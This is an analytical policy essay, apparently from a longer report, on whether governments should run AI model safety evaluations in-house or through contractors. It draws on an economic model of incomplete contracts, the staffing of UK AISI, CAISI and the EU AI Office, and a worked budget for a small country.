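Deciding what the developer may see involves the hardest compromise. Full transcripts would help the developer fix a dangerous ability, but they would also reveal the test. The buyer could instead describe the weakness and write two or three new examples, so that the developer can work on it without seeing the original tasks.

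The law may also limit sharing with other governments. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU that have suitable confidentiality arrangements. UK AISI and CAISI test models but are not regulators, so on a literal reading, the provision would not let the AI Office send them a developer's secrets. The article does allow for warnings, so the office could probably alert them to an urgent danger.

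## When should a government evaluate in-house, and when should it contract?

The choice between government staff and a contractor matters mainly because some of what makes an evaluation good is hard to put in writing. If a contract could describe all of it, the government could give either group the same instructions and reject any work that fell short. The economic question is how staff and contractors each behave in situations their instructions don't cover.

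### What happens when a contract leaves things out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this choice and applies the model to prisons. In the model, a government buys a basic service at an agreed price. The manager who provides it can then look for ways to raise quality, or for ways to cut costs that usually also lower quality, as a private prison might by hiring cheaper guards. The contract is too vague to forbid either.

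A contractor can cut costs without approval, and it keeps the whole saving. If it wants more money for better quality, it has to negotiate, and under the model's assumptions it gets half the gain. A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change, so the government can weigh the harm to quality before it agrees to a cost cut. But the employee gets at most half the gain from a good idea, and less if somebody else could carry it out.

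Suppose effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but does b(e) of harm to quality, and effort i on improving quality is worth β(i). Society does best when the last pound of each kind of effort brings in a pound of net benefit, so c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1. The contractor instead chooses c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1. It cuts costs too much because it ignores the harm b, and it improves quality too little because it gets only half the value of the improvements. An employee chooses (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1, where λ is the share of the gains that depends on keeping that employee, and so puts too little effort into both.

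An invented example shows how the answer can reverse. Suppose £e thousand of effort saves £20√e thousand, £i thousand of effort on quality is worth £20√i thousand, and λ is one half. The table gives the net gain to society.

| Harm to quality for each £1 saved | Contractor | Government staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10p | £155,000 | about £79,000 |
| 80p | £15,000 | about £46,000 |

In the second row, the contractor spends £100,000 of effort to save £200,000 and reduces quality by £160,000. With these figures, in-house staff are the better choice when each £1 saved reduces quality by more than about 63p.

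In the model, the contractor is always cheaper than government staff, but the quality of its work may be higher or lower. Staff are clearly better when the harm from cost-cutting is almost as large as the savings, provided that improvements matter little or staff have nearly as much reason to make them as the contractor does.

### Which evaluation work fits the model?

Elicitation is well suited to in-house work because its quality is hard to judge from a report. A contractor on a fixed fee can use a junior engineer, try fewer prompts and stop early, and its report will look much the same. The model will seem weaker, which officials may take as good news. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI's view that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Interpretation also suits in-house staff, because requiring a contractor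 to report what the scores mean doesn't ensure good judgement.

Computing costs can be large, but they fit Hart and colleagues' model less well. Hart and colleagues rule out cost-sharing because nobody can prove the costs in court, but a buyer can easily check a bill for tokens and pay the actual cost.

The model also applies only weakly to cyber ranges and hosting. Solvers, graders and connection checks reveal many of the faults in a range, and the government can tell whether a host is keeping the service running. If a contractor finds a cheaper way to pass those checks, the government mostly benefits.

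A fair objection to Hart and colleagues' model is that its contractor cares only about money. Several evaluators are non-profits that want the results to be right, and a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to protect its reputation. These motives probably help, but a non-profit on a fixed fee still has wages to pay, and a good reputation depends on buyers being able to recognise good work. The model also assumes that the government can see the quality of the service, even if it can't prove it to a court. A buyer with no experts can't see it, so contracting is riskier for that buyer than the model suggests.

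The events of 2026 also fit the model's account of public employees. UK AISI's staff had accepted open internet access for weaker models and were slow to reconsider that decision, out of inertia rather than to save money. Anthropic's incidents happened in an environment that a contractor had built. Neither arrangement is safe by itself, so a government should put its own ranges through the same checks as a supplier's.

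### Staff, pay and budgets

UK AISI has grown into a large in-house tester. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, up from the 16 reported at the end of its first year in *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, who then led it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October, which is not an annual budget. The Associated Press reported that the American centre's $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British figure, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

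The institute needed special rules to hire these people. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission, which enforces fair recruitment, let the institute appoint a small number of people without open competition if the roles met set conditions and the candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. It then expanded the scheme and extended it to other organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has drawn top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector.

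Such appointments are for fixed periods. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a Head of Testing appointed in April 2025 for 24 months. If a whole team had 24-month posts with staggered starts and nobody stayed on, half of it would leave every year. A government that evaluates in-house may therefore lose what it learns when staff leave. The AI Office's evaluation contracts last three years, a year longer than that post.

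The American centre mixes several kinds of staff. *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported in March that the centre wanted experts through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and work with non-profits, to help it carry out 17 tasks in the administration's AI plan. A guest researcher usually works inside the agency while another organisation pays their salary. This arrangement can bring in a rare skill quickly, but the knowledge leaves with the guest, and the agency has to examine the employer's interests as it would a contractor's.

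The EU's AI Office is hiring evaluators while also using contractors. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings across the office in 2027, if the budget allows. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people in the summer of 2026. New technology specialists may build benchmarks and run evaluations. Other hires will be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, whose duties may include managing contracts. The jobs are open only to EU citizens and start with a one-year term, which can be extended to a total of six years. It makes sense to both hire and contract, because someone has to direct the contractors and decide what their results mean in law.

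### Speed, surge capacity and cost

In-house staff can start testing quickly if they have prepared. The AI Security Institute designs, reviews and approves its tests and drafts the report before it receives a model. Only details such as the final prompts and settings have to wait for the model. A contractor could prepare in the same way, but only if the government paid it before there was a model to test. Starting a purchase when a developer offers a model would usually be too late, because DSIT has taken as long as three months to choose a supplier after bids closed.

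Contractors are most useful when the work is uneven. If an employee costs £120,000 a year in total and a contractor with the same skills costs £1,000 a day, the contractor is cheaper when the government needs those skills for fewer than 120 days a year. A virologist who works on two three-week tests would cost £30,000 as a contractor. Somebody who reads agents' transcripts has work nearly every week and should be on staff.

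This comparison slightly undervalues employees, who can write the next test during quiet weeks. It also assumes that the contractor is available when needed. Developers may want the same specialists just before a release, so a government that relies on outside help in busy weeks may have to pay a retainer.

### Secrets, independence and accountability

UK AISI's case for state-run evaluation rests largely on national security information, which it says state-backed evaluators have a "unique capability" to use in their tests. This is convincing for threat models and for interpreting results, but much less so for work that needs no secret information. In-house evaluation also still needs internal barriers. UK AISI limits what its staff can see, with named groups for each role and code names for companies and tests.

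Government evaluators work closely with ministers. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, a job advertisement, describes the work as "directly supporting ministers". The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. This closeness can get findings to a decision-maker quickly, but staff may hesitate to publish a finding that contradicts a policy. A contractor is less close to ministers, though they may control its next contract.

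So far the institute has been willing to give unwelcome news. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems. A legal guarantee of independence would be more reliable than this record. In their account of the first year, Ilott and Leung expected a planned law to give the institute more power and independence, but as of November 2026 it still had no legal power to demand a model.

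Working for the state doesn't make people independent of developers either. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee, objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, had taken a senior role at Anthropic. UK AISI also depends on companies for access. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, defended close work with developers on the ground that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in their models. Those findings are a benefit, and a contractor would need similar cooperation to produce them. A public body should therefore hold its own staff to the conflict-of-interest rules it writes for bidders.

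Parliament can question a public body more directly than it can question a supplier, but this can be slow. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that its July 2026 request to meet the institute was not confirmed for almost two months. The date it was then offered fell when its members were away. With a contractor, the committee might also have faced confidentiality clauses.

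If a government runs a test itself and the test harms an outsider, it can't blame anyone else for how the test was run. If it hires a contractor, the contractor and its insurer can share the cost, but the government and the contractor may argue about who was at fault, which delays compensation for the victim.

### Criticism of UK AISI's operating model

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has been very effective but relies too much on early access to models, which the White House's request interrupted in September. They want it to help build up British evaluation firms. The institute would help set requirements for work on critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify firms that met them, giving the government a list of likely suppliers. They concede that the institute would need a wider remit and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

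More contracting could free the institute's staff from routine work, but its experts would have to write the requirements first, which would add to their work before it saved them any. It would not solve the access problem, because a British firm has no more right to an unreleased model than the institute does.

The business magazine Raconteur also complains that the institute's findings aren't binding and its methods aren't standardised. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to differences between British and American tests. Only a change in the law could make the findings binding, whoever runs the tests. Common standards would make results easier to compare, and joint exercises with other countries are a step towards them, but if every government ran identical tests, they would all miss the same things.

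### What the law reserves to officials

American law is the most explicit. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines "inherently governmental" functions as those so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. Examples in procurement rules include setting policy, awarding contracts, and accepting or rejecting a contractor's work. A contractor may recommend that the American testing centre reject a faulty cyber range, but an official must decide.

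The European Union's financial rules allow private contractors to do technical and preparatory work for the AI Office, but not to exercise public authority or discretion. A contractor can therefore report that a model solved a capture-the-flag challenge in 30% of attempts, but the Commission decides whether the developer broke the AI Act.

British law restricts contracting out less. The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers contract out some statutory functions, with exceptions such as powers to enter and search property. UK AISI has no statutory power over developers, so the law requires little of its work to stay in-house. Ministers would still be accountable for deciding whether to warn hospitals.

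### Dividing the work by task

| Task | What favours staff | What favours contractors | Suggested division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Secret intelligence, and knowledge of the decision to be made | Knowledge of a particular industry | Staff lead and outside experts advise |
| Test writing | Control over the answers | Rare expertise, and the need for many tasks | Contractors write most tasks; staff write the secret ones |
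| Range building | Knowledge of government systems | Engineering capacity, and quality that the buyer can check | Contractors |
| Running tests | A quick start, and control over elicitation | Extra people in busy weeks | Both |
| Interpretation | Secret context, and judgement that a contract can't specify | A second opinion from outside the government | Staff, with an outside reviewer for important results |
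| Final judgement | Legal authority and public accountability | Nothing beyond advice | Officials alone |

The choice between government staff and a contractor is hardest for running the tests. This work includes elicitation, where a contractor's cost-cutting does the most harm, but it also needs the most people at short notice. One solution is for staff to run the first few attempts and settle the prompts and token budget. A contractor can then run the remaining hundreds of attempts while staff read a sample of the transcripts as they arrive.

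Government staff should do most of the interpretation, even when no secret information is involved. Someone has to judge what a 30% success rate means given what the country's firms can withstand, and then defend that conclusion to a minister who doesn't like it. An outside reviewer can catch errors, and is most useful when a ministry would welcome a low score.

### Knowing enough to buy well

A government that contracts out most of its evaluations still needs experts, first of all to write the specification. DSIT asked for a solver for every task on its cyber ranges and required the ranges to work with Inspect. A department that had never run such a test might have asked for "a realistic simulated network" and received something it couldn't use.

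A department that contracts out its evaluations still needs its own engineers to reject bad work. Suppose a contractor with a £200,000 fee can save £40,000 by cutting short its elicitation, and would lose the whole fee if caught. Doing so saves it money on average if the chance of being caught is below 20%. An engineer who reads the transcripts and repeats a few attempts could well raise the chance above 20%. If nobody in the department can follow a transcript, the penalty deters very little.

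In-house experts also let a government change suppliers. If only the contractor can operate the harness, it can raise its price at renewal, and the government will have to pay or start again. A second contractor can supervise the first, but somebody in government still has to decide who is right when they disagree.

Hart and colleagues also give political reasons for caution. A politician who takes bribes will tend to contract out too much, because a secure contract is worth more to a supplier than an insecure public job. One who rewards supporters with public jobs will contract out too little. Even an honest politician, if lazy, can sign a poor contract and fail to enforce it. Experts inside the department make a bad contract harder to overlook, though they can't eliminate corruption.

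### A country with five technical staff

A hypothetical country of five million people fears AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals. It has five technical staff, who together cost €600,000 and work about 1,100 days a year. It has another €1.4 million to spend. Watching tests around the clock would take the whole team, so the country can't copy UK AISI on a smaller scale.

A small government can start with Inspect and the dozens of evaluations that UK AISI has released for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes already use the software. Developers may not offer a small government their unreleased models, so most of its tests will be on models already public.

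| Work in one year | Staff days | Other spending |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, with hospitals and the intelligence service | 100 | None |
| Specification and choice of suppliers | 150 | None |
| A hospital range and its tasks | 150, for acceptance tests | €500,000 |
| Contracted test runs on two models | 200, for reading transcripts and checking logs | €750,000, including computing |
| The team's own tests on published models | 300 | €50,000 for computing |
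| Interpretation and advice to ministers | 100 | €50,000 for an outside review |
| Reserve | 100 | €50,000 |

The 300 days of in-house testing keep the team able to recognise bad work and let the government respond quickly in an emergency. If a developer releases a worrying model, the team can run public tests within days and report the results to ministers as provisional, while the contractor prepares the full run under terms agreed months before.

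The country should hire people whose skills overlap. If only one of its five staff is a security engineer and that person leaves, it can no longer check a cyber range. It doesn't need a biologist on staff, because it can borrow one from the public health service for a few weeks and buy the rest of the biology work. A neighbouring country with the same problem could share the cost of the range, as long as each government keeps people who can interpret the results.

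If the budget fell to €1 million, the country should give up its own hospital range before any of the five staff, because the staff could still run public tasks and look for a partner willing to lend a range.
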